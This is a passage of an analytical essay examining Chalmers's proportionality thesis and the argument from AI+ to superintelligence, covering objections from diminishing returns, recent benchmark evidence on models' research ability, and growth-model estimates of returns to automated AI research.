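# Chalmers's proportionality thesis and the argument from AI+ to AI++

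## What does Chalmers argue, and where does the proportionality thesis come in?

The proportionality thesis is the claim that when machines design machines, a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named the thesis in *The Singularity*, where he argues that once artificial intelligence passes the human level, it will go on to far exceed that level unless something intervenes. He relies on the thesis to get from the first stage to the second. The thesis bears directly only on whether superintelligence would follow, not on how soon it would follow or whether anyone would choose to build it.

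### Good's argument and the speed explosion

The reasoning predates the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

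Good left the repetition implicit, as Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but Chalmers spells it out. A machine more intelligent than people can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. This follows only if better thinkers are also better designers at every step.

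Ray Solomonoff (1985) made a separate argument about speed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. He then added machines to this community. Once the machines equal the human community in size, costs halve every two years, the same money buys more machines, and the pace rises again. In his equations, the size of the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equivalent to a tenth of the human community, that date is about 11 years off. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but thought hundredfold growth over the 11 years was very likely.

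Chalmers quotes the better-known version, a series of halvings from a 1996 essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, so the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, never exceeds four years. Ord credits this series to Solomonoff, whose own model has the same feedback in a different form. In a mailing-list post headed *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and added that it ignored increases in intelligence.

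Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence by stipulating that a machine thinking the same thoughts twice as fast does not count as more intelligent. He also shows how the two could increase together. Suppose that within two subjective years each machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this can go on forever. Each generation then takes half as much calendar time as the one before, so infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level. Chalmers notes that physics rules out the endless version, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range.

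Progress in this example is fast almost entirely because hardware speed doubles with each generation. With gains of 10% per generation, multiplying intelligence by a hundred takes 49 generations, since 1.1 to the 48th power is about 97 and to the 49th about 107. At a constant two years per generation, that would take 98 years. With the doublings, the 49th generation arrives less than a millionth of a second before the four-year limit, on hardware more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first machine's.

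### Three premises

Chalmers defines three terms before stating his own argument. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument has an equivalence premise (there will be AI before long), an extension premise (AI+ will follow soon after AI) and an amplification premise (AI++ will follow soon after AI+). "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which Chalmers considers conservative. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them. Chalmers deliberately keeps this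 definition narrow, because the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater. A limit on what a system is able to design would therefore count against the argument itself, not as a defeater.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He supports the extension premise by arguing that people can improve programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution, so whichever of these methods first yields AI should yield AI+ after further work. Emulating a brain more exactly would not make it smarter, but he expects emulation to help people find a method that they can extend to AI+.

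The extension premise requires only a modest improvement on a method that already works, while the amplification premise requires a gain in intelligence comparable to the gap between a mouse and a genius. Chalmers does not expect any single method to produce a gain that large. He relies instead on each generation of systems to find better methods than the last.

### The induction over generations

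Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be human or artificial, AI₀. He defines δ as how much more intelligent AI₁ is than AI₀, and calls one system "significantly" more intelligent than another when the gap is at least δ. For later generations, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ.

Chalmers then needs one substantive claim, that if a system is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator could have created. AI₀ created AI₁, so the most intelligent system AI₀ could create is at least as intelligent as AI₁. By the claim, AI₁ can then create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. Absent defeaters, it does so, and the result is AI₂. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, which is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and enough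 repetitions lead to AI++.

The proportionality thesis is the substantive claim in the argument, and Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption. In his prose version, increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". The rest of the argument is definition and mathematical induction. The induction doesn't specify how soon AI++ will follow AI+, so Chalmers gets "soon after" from an extra assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

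The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of gains, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit and stops short of superintelligence. Chalmers (2012) answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that δ is by definition a fixed minimum gain, so a shrinking series is not the one in his argument. This is logically correct, but someone who expects the gains to shrink (Chalmers's example is 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%) can accept the definition and still deny the premise that every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question.

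### The argument without "intelligence"

So far the argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that one can compare across humans and machines, which many researchers doubt. Chalmers offers a second version that works with any cognitive capacity. Let G be a measure that assigns each system a positive number for some capacity, such as programming ability. Let G′(x) be the highest value of G among the systems that x is able to create. G *strictly tracks* G′ if, for any two systems a and b with G(a) > G(b),

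G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Stated in terms of ratios, the proportionality thesis means, for example, that if one designer is 10% better than another, the best system it can create is at least 10% better too.

Chalmers calls G *self-amplifying* relative to a starting system x if G′(x) > G(x), so that x can create something better than itself, and G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream of x. A system is downstream of x if a chain of creations leads from x to it and G rises at each step. Suppose humans are the starting system, AI₀, and let δ now be the ratio of G(AI₁) to G(AI₀). AI₁ has δ times its creator's G, so its G′ is at least δ times its creator's G′, which was at least G(AI₁). AI₁ can therefore create a system with at least δ times its own G. The same step applies to each later generation, so G grows without limit.

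Proportionality is not enough without the first condition. Suppose every system can design systems only up to 90% of its own level, so that G′ is 0.9 × G everywhere. The thesis holds perfectly, because a designer twice as good as another produces systems twice as good. Yet a chain that starts at 100 continues with 90, 81 and 72.9. The thesis concerns how design ability changes as designers improve, and it leaves open whether any designer can surpass itself. Chalmers has to establish that through his case that humans can build AI+.

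*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) formally defines a machine's intelligence by which computable ordinals it knows (ordinals extend counting past the infinite). On that measure, a machine that knows its successor's code, and knows that the successor's mathematics is truthful, can design only a successor less intelligent than itself. The result depends heavily on that knowledge. It may not apply to two machines that each write part of a successor and keep their code secret from each other, and it does not apply to an engineer who trains a system with no guarantee that its mathematics is truthful.

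The remaining letter, H, stands for whatever capacity people care about, since an explosion in programming ability matters mainly for what comes with it. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system has more H than that. Large increases in G may bring only small increases in H, so long as H has no ceiling. If G explodes and loosely tracks H, then H explodes as well. Chalmers finds loose tracking plausible for specific reasoning abilities and much less so for happiness. However, he notes that better designers need not be happier themselves if they are better at creating happy systems, a capacity he labels H′.

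Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, mostly agreed with this analysis and thought it a clever way to avoid defining intelligence. He complained that it does not describe what a society of such beings would be like, or what outside observers would see explode.

### Ratios, increments and the choice of scale

The 2012 reply contains a third wording. Among systems of a certain class, Chalmers now writes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If δ is a difference, as it was in the induction, this is not the same claim as the one about ratios. Let the first designer stand at 100 and its best product at 110:

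| Generation | Ratio wording: 10% per step | Increment wording: 10 points per step | Ratio column on a base-10 logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 259 | 200 | 2.41 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 590 | 4.03 |

The first step is the same in both cases, but a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations under the ratio wording and 990 under the increment wording. The increment case violates strict tracking, because a designer at 110 is 10% better than one at 100, while its best product, at 120, is only about 9% better than 110. Intelligence still rises past every finite level. The ratio wording is therefore stronger than Chalmers needs to conclude that AI++ would come, though the choice of wording could greatly affect when. In 2010 Chalmers wrote of "proportionate increases", which fits the ratio wording more naturally, but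 he did not define the term.

The last column of the table shows a deeper difficulty by measuring the machines from the ratio column on a logarithmic scale. Each generation adds the same 0.041, so the percentage gain falls from 2.1% at the first step to about 1% at the 49th. The ratio thesis is therefore true of these machines on the original scale but false on the logarithmic one. The increment thesis on the logarithmic scale is the same as the ratio thesis on the original scale, because equal ratios of a quantity are equal differences of its logarithm. The 2010 and 2012 wordings could thus be a single claim expressed on two different scales. The difficulty is worse on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 and never reaches 1, because even the additions have to shrink towards zero.

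Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, and he restricted the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgments of intelligence. He also suggested treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, provided that this multiple is large enough on the chosen scale to deserve the name superintelligence.

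Rescaling intelligence cannot change which machine is able to design which, or whether the chain ever reaches a system that stands to humans as humans stand to mice. But even if each machine can design a better one, the chain might creep towards a level well short of AI++. Ruling that out takes a claim about the *size* of the gains, which requires a scale. Ord observes that even researchers who think intelligence is real and important do not agree on what it is, so anyone who asserts or denies the proportionality thesis has to say what they are measuring.

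Chalmers's argument needs a weaker thesis than the word "always" in his prose version suggests. People need only be able to build an AI+ that belongs to some class of systems whose members can always produce a significantly better member of the same class. Chalmers does not expect the thesis to hold for all possible systems or all the way to infinity. It has to hold for only one value of δ, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps 100. Any steady gain above about 4.7% per generation is enough for a hundredfold increase within 100 generations. If the capacity people care about requires a thousandfold increase in G, gains of 10% per generation produce it in 73 generations.

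These restrictions make the thesis much easier to defend, but the defender must then identify the class, and Chalmers suggests only "a subset of architectures, say". In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the original article, he said he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it.

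## Why believe that smarter systems are proportionately better designers?

Chalmers argues for the thesis in only a few paragraphs, mostly by answering possible objections. One is that intelligence might have an upper limit, which would leave designers near the limit with little to gain. Another is that returns might diminish, so that each generation adds a smaller percentage than the last. A third is that more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Chalmers finds "some plausibility" in the thesis, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence, and doesn't claim to have a knockdown argument for it. Most of the direct criticism came after his 2012 reply.

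### Ceilings and shrinking gains

Chalmers accepts that physics and the theory of computation may limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think humans are near those limits. It would be surprising if evolution, which produced human intelligence only recently, had already come close to the highest possible level. McDermott doubts that AI++ is possible, but he also thinks it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were the maximum possible.

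This is a good reason to expect that intelligence above the human level is possible, but a weaker reason to expect that AI++ is possible, since AI++ is far above that level. Even if the upper limit on intelligence is very high, each improvement towards it could be very small.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, his term for reasons why no capacity would amplify itself. In his example, each gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), so the system never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. The table compares this series with a constant gain of 10% and with a gain that shrinks more slowly, equal to 10% divided by the generation number. All three start at 100.

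| Generation | Constant: 10% every time | Halving: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | Slower decline: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 100 | about 1.4 million | 121.4 | 166.7 |

The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a similar example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He writes that if each generation's improvement is half the previous one, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. This is right if the first improvement equals half the starting level. Walsh concludes that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed bound.

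In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied that many diminishing series have no bound. His example is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually exceeds every finite number. The last column of the table applies the same pattern to Chalmers's percentages. The system eventually passes every level of intelligence, but extremely slowly. Its intelligence takes about 620 generations to double and roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ to increase a hundredfold. Chalmers allows for perhaps 100 generations, so an unbounded series of this kind wouldn't help his argument.

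The argument can still work if the gains shrink. If the gain per generation starts at 10% and never falls below 5%, a hundredfold increase takes fewer than 100 generations. Yampolskiy also thinks it just as possible that returns will not diminish, because a better system may make discoveries with a larger effect on its successor. The outcome depends on how quickly the gains would shrink, and neither he nor Walsh has evidence about that.

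McDermott's objection that ever smaller gains converge is correct about the halving column. Chalmers answers that δ is a fixed minimum gain. In that column, the first machine is at 110, 10 points above its creator, so δ is 10 points. The best machine it can build is at 115.5, only 5.5 points higher. That machine is by definition not an AI₂, so the chain ends at AI₁ even though the induction is valid.

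McDermott also objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that McDermott had not addressed his reasons for expecting later systems to find new methods. Those reasons are his comparison of human designers and his claim that designers can skip over bad designs to reach good ones.

Chalmers's fallback, if intelligence does level off, is to add speed and numbers. He suggests that a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Walsh objects to this type of argument on the grounds that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn.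 Walsh's objection is weaker against Chalmers's example, because the minds being sped up are already those of geniuses. But Chalmers stipulates that speed is not intelligence, so in using this fallback he gives up the proportionality thesis and defends an outcome that resembles AI++ in its effects.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers suspects that the thesis, if anything, understates the gains. He argues that a 10% increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, which would raise the next generation's capacities by significantly more than 10%. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average human. The difference in their design ability is relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average human designs "nothing of importance".

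In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad treats this comparison as Chalmers's only evidence and makes two objections. First, it samples a single moment. Critics can agree that the thesis held at some point in the history of computing, because they deny that it will hold through a long process of self-improvement. Second, the moment is unusually favorable, since the early designers of computers still had the easiest discoveries ahead of them. (Thorstad has separate evidence that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.) Chalmers can reply that he needs the pattern to last for perhaps 100 generations, not forever. But all of those generations come after AI+, and a comparison between two humans covers none of them.

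Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. The thesis starts from a difference in intelligence, but the Turing example starts from a difference in design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. If so, the example shows that intelligence and design ability can be only loosely connected.

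Chalmers could avoid this by using the version of his argument that drops intelligence and treats design ability as the capacity that amplifies itself. Thorstad thinks this repair fails for two reasons. It isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, and Turing's achievements are good evidence that the gap in design ability between him and an average person was very large, not small.

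The example is also a poor measure of proportion. Proportionality compares the ratio between two designers with the ratio between the best systems they can create. If one of those systems has almost no capability, the second ratio is enormous even when the other system is modest. The example does support the existence of thresholds, where a little more ability makes the difference between designing a computer and not designing one. A series of such thresholds could let a chain of machines improve a great deal, but the chain could equally end at a threshold that none of its machines can cross.

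### Leaping between designs

The other positive argument addresses the risk that a designer who makes only small changes will get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is less likely than it sounds because designs can vary in an enormous number of respects, so there are many paths to a better one. Designers can also see a promising region of possible designs some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". He allows that some regions may be unreachable by either small changes or leaps, but expects the two together to lead far beyond ordinary human capacities.

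Hill-leaping lets a designer move straight to a distant design, while evolution has to proceed through intermediate forms that survive. This advantage makes it more believable that better designs are within reach, as Chalmers claims. But he gives no reason to think that a designer that is 10% more intelligent finds designs that are 10% better. How far a designer can leap might depend mainly on how many experiments it can run, or on luck.

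### The superteacher

Chalmers reports a parody that shows how much Good's argument depends on the size of the gains. It grew out of a discussion in Berkeley, where a teacher in the audience remarked that the reasoning about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. In the parody, people train a superteacher who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still. This would lead to a "teaching explosion" that would leave current education far behind.

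Chalmers sees two likely flaws in the superteacher argument. First, people may be unable to train a superteacher, because ordinary teacher training does not obviously extend that far. Second, a teacher who is 10% better than another may not have pupils who are 10% better at teaching. This proportionality arguably fails even for ordinary teachers, and with extraordinary ones the limits of the human brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

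The parody has the same structure as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to find a relevant difference between teaching and design. One obvious difference is that teachers must work with the brains their pupils already have, while a designer of machines can change the architecture, the learning method and the hardware. This accounts for the limits that the brain places on teaching, but it does not explain why gains in design should be proportionate when gains in teaching are not. Chalmers says only that a defender of Good's argument can argue for such a difference.

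### Skill at a task and skill at self-improvement

Walsh attacks the connection between intelligence and design more directly, arguing that talk of a singularity confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's own intelligence at that task. His example is Chalmers's remark that people who produce AI by machine learning will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Chalmers makes that remark to support the step from AI to AI+, where people can still do the improving, not to state the proportionality thesis. But the objection still applies to the thesis, because later generations of AI have to improve on themselves.

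Walsh's main example is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. By 2016 it had greatly improved speech recognition, largely through more data and larger networks. Better speech recognition did not lead to better deep learning, and every improvement in the algorithms came from human researchers. He makes a similar point about people, who find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general. Scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century.

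Yampolskiy responds to Walsh's objection by appealing to the definition of superintelligence. A system that outperforms people in every domain also outperforms them in computer science and AI research, so it will improve intelligence further if that is possible. He concedes that this possibility remains speculative, and calls the objection probably the strongest of the six in the paper.

This is a larger concession than it seems, because Chalmers has to apply the thesis to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human but need not be better at everything. A machine could count as AI+ because of its mathematical ability and memory and still be a mediocre AI researcher. Even a machine that is better than people at AI research might be only slightly better, and Yampolskiy's definition does not determine how much more intelligent it would make its successor.

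The speech recognition example is dated. A program that transcribes speech cannot work on its own algorithm, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about systems that can. Current models can write software and draft research plans, so researchers can check whether the most generally capable models are also the best at research.

### General ability and research ability in current models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures both. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for general ability. For its automation reports, Epoch tests models on its staff's own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the models' work by the same standards as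 human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported on the successors of those two models, and on four other models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two that led the general index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

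The models with the highest general scores therefore still fell short of the standard for professional work at Epoch. General ability and research ability may still rise together, since the higher-scoring models could have come closer to that standard than the others. The tasks are also a small sample of one organization's work, and Epoch's staff study AI systems rather than build them.

The ranking of models can even reverse depending on the skill measured. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. Astra led overall by 166 to 164, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Building AI systems involves a lot of software engineering, so the model with the higher overall score was not clearly better at building them.

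Research taste, the judgment of which problems to pursue and which methods to try, is harder to measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests it by giving models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and comparing their proposals with papers published in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the human papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Agreement with human papers is a questionable standard by itself, because it penalizes good ideas that no person had. However, experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which was which also preferred the human work. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

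*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) scores 14 models on choices between courses of action in long tasks, using two methods to construct the questions. Mean accuracy on research choices was about 51% under both methods, while on engineering choices it was 58% under one and 36% under the other. That 22-point difference between methods is larger than the gap between research and engineering scores under either method, which is a reason for caution about treating any one of these scores as a measure of design ability.

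These results lend limited support to the worry that a more intelligent system may not be a better designer. They do not test the proportionality thesis, which concerns the best successor a system is able to create. The models in these studies did tasks, wrote proposals and made choices, but none built another model. When a company releases a better version, its engineers, data and computing hardware have contributed too, so we cannot tell from the improvement what the earlier version could have created alone. The scores are also unsuitable for comparing proportions, because a grade that stops at 100% cannot keep rising by 10% per generation, however good the systems become. Finally, a weak connection between intelligence and design ability among models that fall short of Epoch's employees might become stronger or weaker among AI+ systems.

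A direct test would give models of different ability the same computing power, data and time, have each build a successor without human help, and compare the successors on a scale chosen in advance. The test would need at least two rounds, because the constant and halving series in the table are identical after the first generation and differ only from the second, when they reach 121 and 115.5.

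## Do diminishing returns to AI research break the argument?

Most of the evidence on whether gains shrink comes from the history of research, where people have measured returns over decades. Thorstad uses this history to argue that growth in machine intelligence would slow long before machines became superintelligent. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are shrewder and live deeper.

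### Harder ideas and flat performance

Thorstad's main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. The industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by putting far more labor and capital into research. Thorstad sees the same pattern elsewhere. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems are difficult no matter who works on them.

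Thorstad's other growth objection is that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling has risen only linearly while computing power has risen exponentially. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

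Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate now is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR tracks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. In the data used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. This answers the challenge as Thorstad states it, but a model with twice the time horizon need not be twice as intelligent, and much of the growth came from more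 computing power.

### A workforce that grows with its own output

As ideas get harder to find, progress slows only if research effort fails to keep up. It failed to keep up in agriculture, but chip research grew enough to sustain Moore's law for four decades, even though a doubling took eighteen times as much research effort at the end as at the start. AI research is new in that its product can do the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

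The automated workforce could also grow much faster than any human one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for a singularity already allow for diminishing returns, so the disagreement is about their size.

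The disagreement is also about how much growth the argument needs. Thorstad argues against a hypothesis of sustained, very fast growth. He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and he regards exponential growth as often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But twenty years is soon enough for Chalmers, whose "soon after" means within decades. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply similarly, distinguishing a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one that requires less. They argue that the objections have much less force against the weak version, and that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong growth assumptions, using data on machine learning and a model of their own.

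### The growth model

Models of this feedback usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. Ȧ is the rate at which A increases, and L is the amount of research labor. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher and is unrelated to the δ in Chalmers's induction. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is positive and represents ideas getting harder to find.

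With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate Ȧ/A equals δL^λA^(−β), which falls as A rises. This is Thorstad's first objection in symbols. Once AI does all the research, labor is the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

Ȧ = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

The growth rate is now δC^λA^(λ−β). With C fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β therefore has a threshold at 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort, and it measures how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β. His r also crosses 1 when λ equals β, but away from that point the two numbers usually differ. With λ = 1 and β = ½, for example, r is 2 in the sense used here and 1.5 in Ord's.)

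To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose r is 2. Doubling cumulative research then doubles efficiency twice, so the workforce becomes four times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce completes it in half the time the last one took. If r is ½, the workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.4, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

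By this measure, Thorstad's chip example has high returns. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so r is roughly 5. People were still doing the research, so better chips added few researchers and progress did not accelerate. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with explosive growth, provided that the product can replace the researchers.

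### Slowing down and stopping

The next table compares three values of r. In each case λ is 1, computing power is fixed, and efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% per unit of time.

| | r = 0.5 (β = 2) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at time t | 1 + t | e^t | 1/(1 − t/2)² |
| Time to a tenfold increase | 9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Time to a hundredfold increase | 99 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
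| Time to a thousandfold increase | 999 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Growth rate after a hundredfold increase | 1% | 100% | 1,000% |

In the last column, efficiency becomes infinite at time 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and the usual view is that the equation stops describing reality before then.

The first column is more important for Chalmers's argument. Its growth rate falls towards zero, but efficiency still passes every finite level, so an r below 1 threatens only the claim that AI++ would come soon after AI+. If the unit of time is a year, a hundredfold increase takes about a century at r = 0.5, which is too late for Chalmers's "within decades". Chalmers's shrinking series of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on does have a ceiling, so it threatens the claim that AI++ would arrive at all.

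The columns also match the two wordings of the proportionality thesis. If generations are equally long, each one adds the same amount to efficiency at r = 0.5 and multiplies it by the same factor at r = 1. So even the slowing case in the table satisfies the increment wording.

No value of r produces a ceiling in this model, because the term A^(1−β) never reaches zero. A ceiling requires an extra term. Ord gives the example of subtracting a small quadratic term from exponential growth, which makes the curve level off at a fixed height. Near the start, this curve is almost identical to the exponential one. Historical estimates of r can therefore provide some evidence about whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, but very little about whether it eventually stops.

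### Estimates of r

The most commonly cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). They compared growth in software efficiency with the number of research papers, as a proxy for research effort, in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report the central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

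Ho and Whitfill are less confident in their own numbers. Papers on language models leave out useful work from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Including academic research might raise r, since it has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. They also had only average growth rates for software progress, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

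They also estimated r from data on OpenAI since late 2022. The company's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 per year and its staff at about 0.85, while training efficiency in the field improved at about 1.1. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, research inputs grew at about 1.15, which makes r about 0.96. They calculate that if progress depends on experiments for which computing power is not growing, all their estimates should be divided by three, which puts every one below 1.

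Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two further errors in some earlier analyses, with opposite effects. The analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, so the true r could be higher. They also ignored that some innovations help mainly in very large training runs, and this dependence on scale makes an explosion harder to achieve with fixed computing power.

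Tadepalli compares several published estimates, including one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) and one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024). The table adds what each estimate would imply for a hundredfold gain, again assuming λ = 1 and initial growth of 100% per unit of time. The ranges are not all the same type of statistical interval.

| Field and source | Central r (range) | Time at the central value | Time across the range |
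|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 7.7 | 3.6 to 66 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 3.2 | 1.3 to 666 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 3.0 | 1.7 to 12 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.9 | 1.4 to 4.0 |
| Mainly the cost of running models, Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 4.0 | 1.6 to 227 |

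The central values of r fall on both sides of 1, but the times they imply differ only by a factor of about four. For a gain of limited size, it matters little whether r is slightly above or below this threshold. A hundredfold increase takes 6.0 units of time at r = 0.9 and 3.8 at r = 1.1. Whether r could be as low as 0.4 or 0.5 matters much more, and three of the five ranges include values that low or come close.

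### Many weak researchers and one strong one

In the standard model, L is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI model would be as good as a much more capable one.

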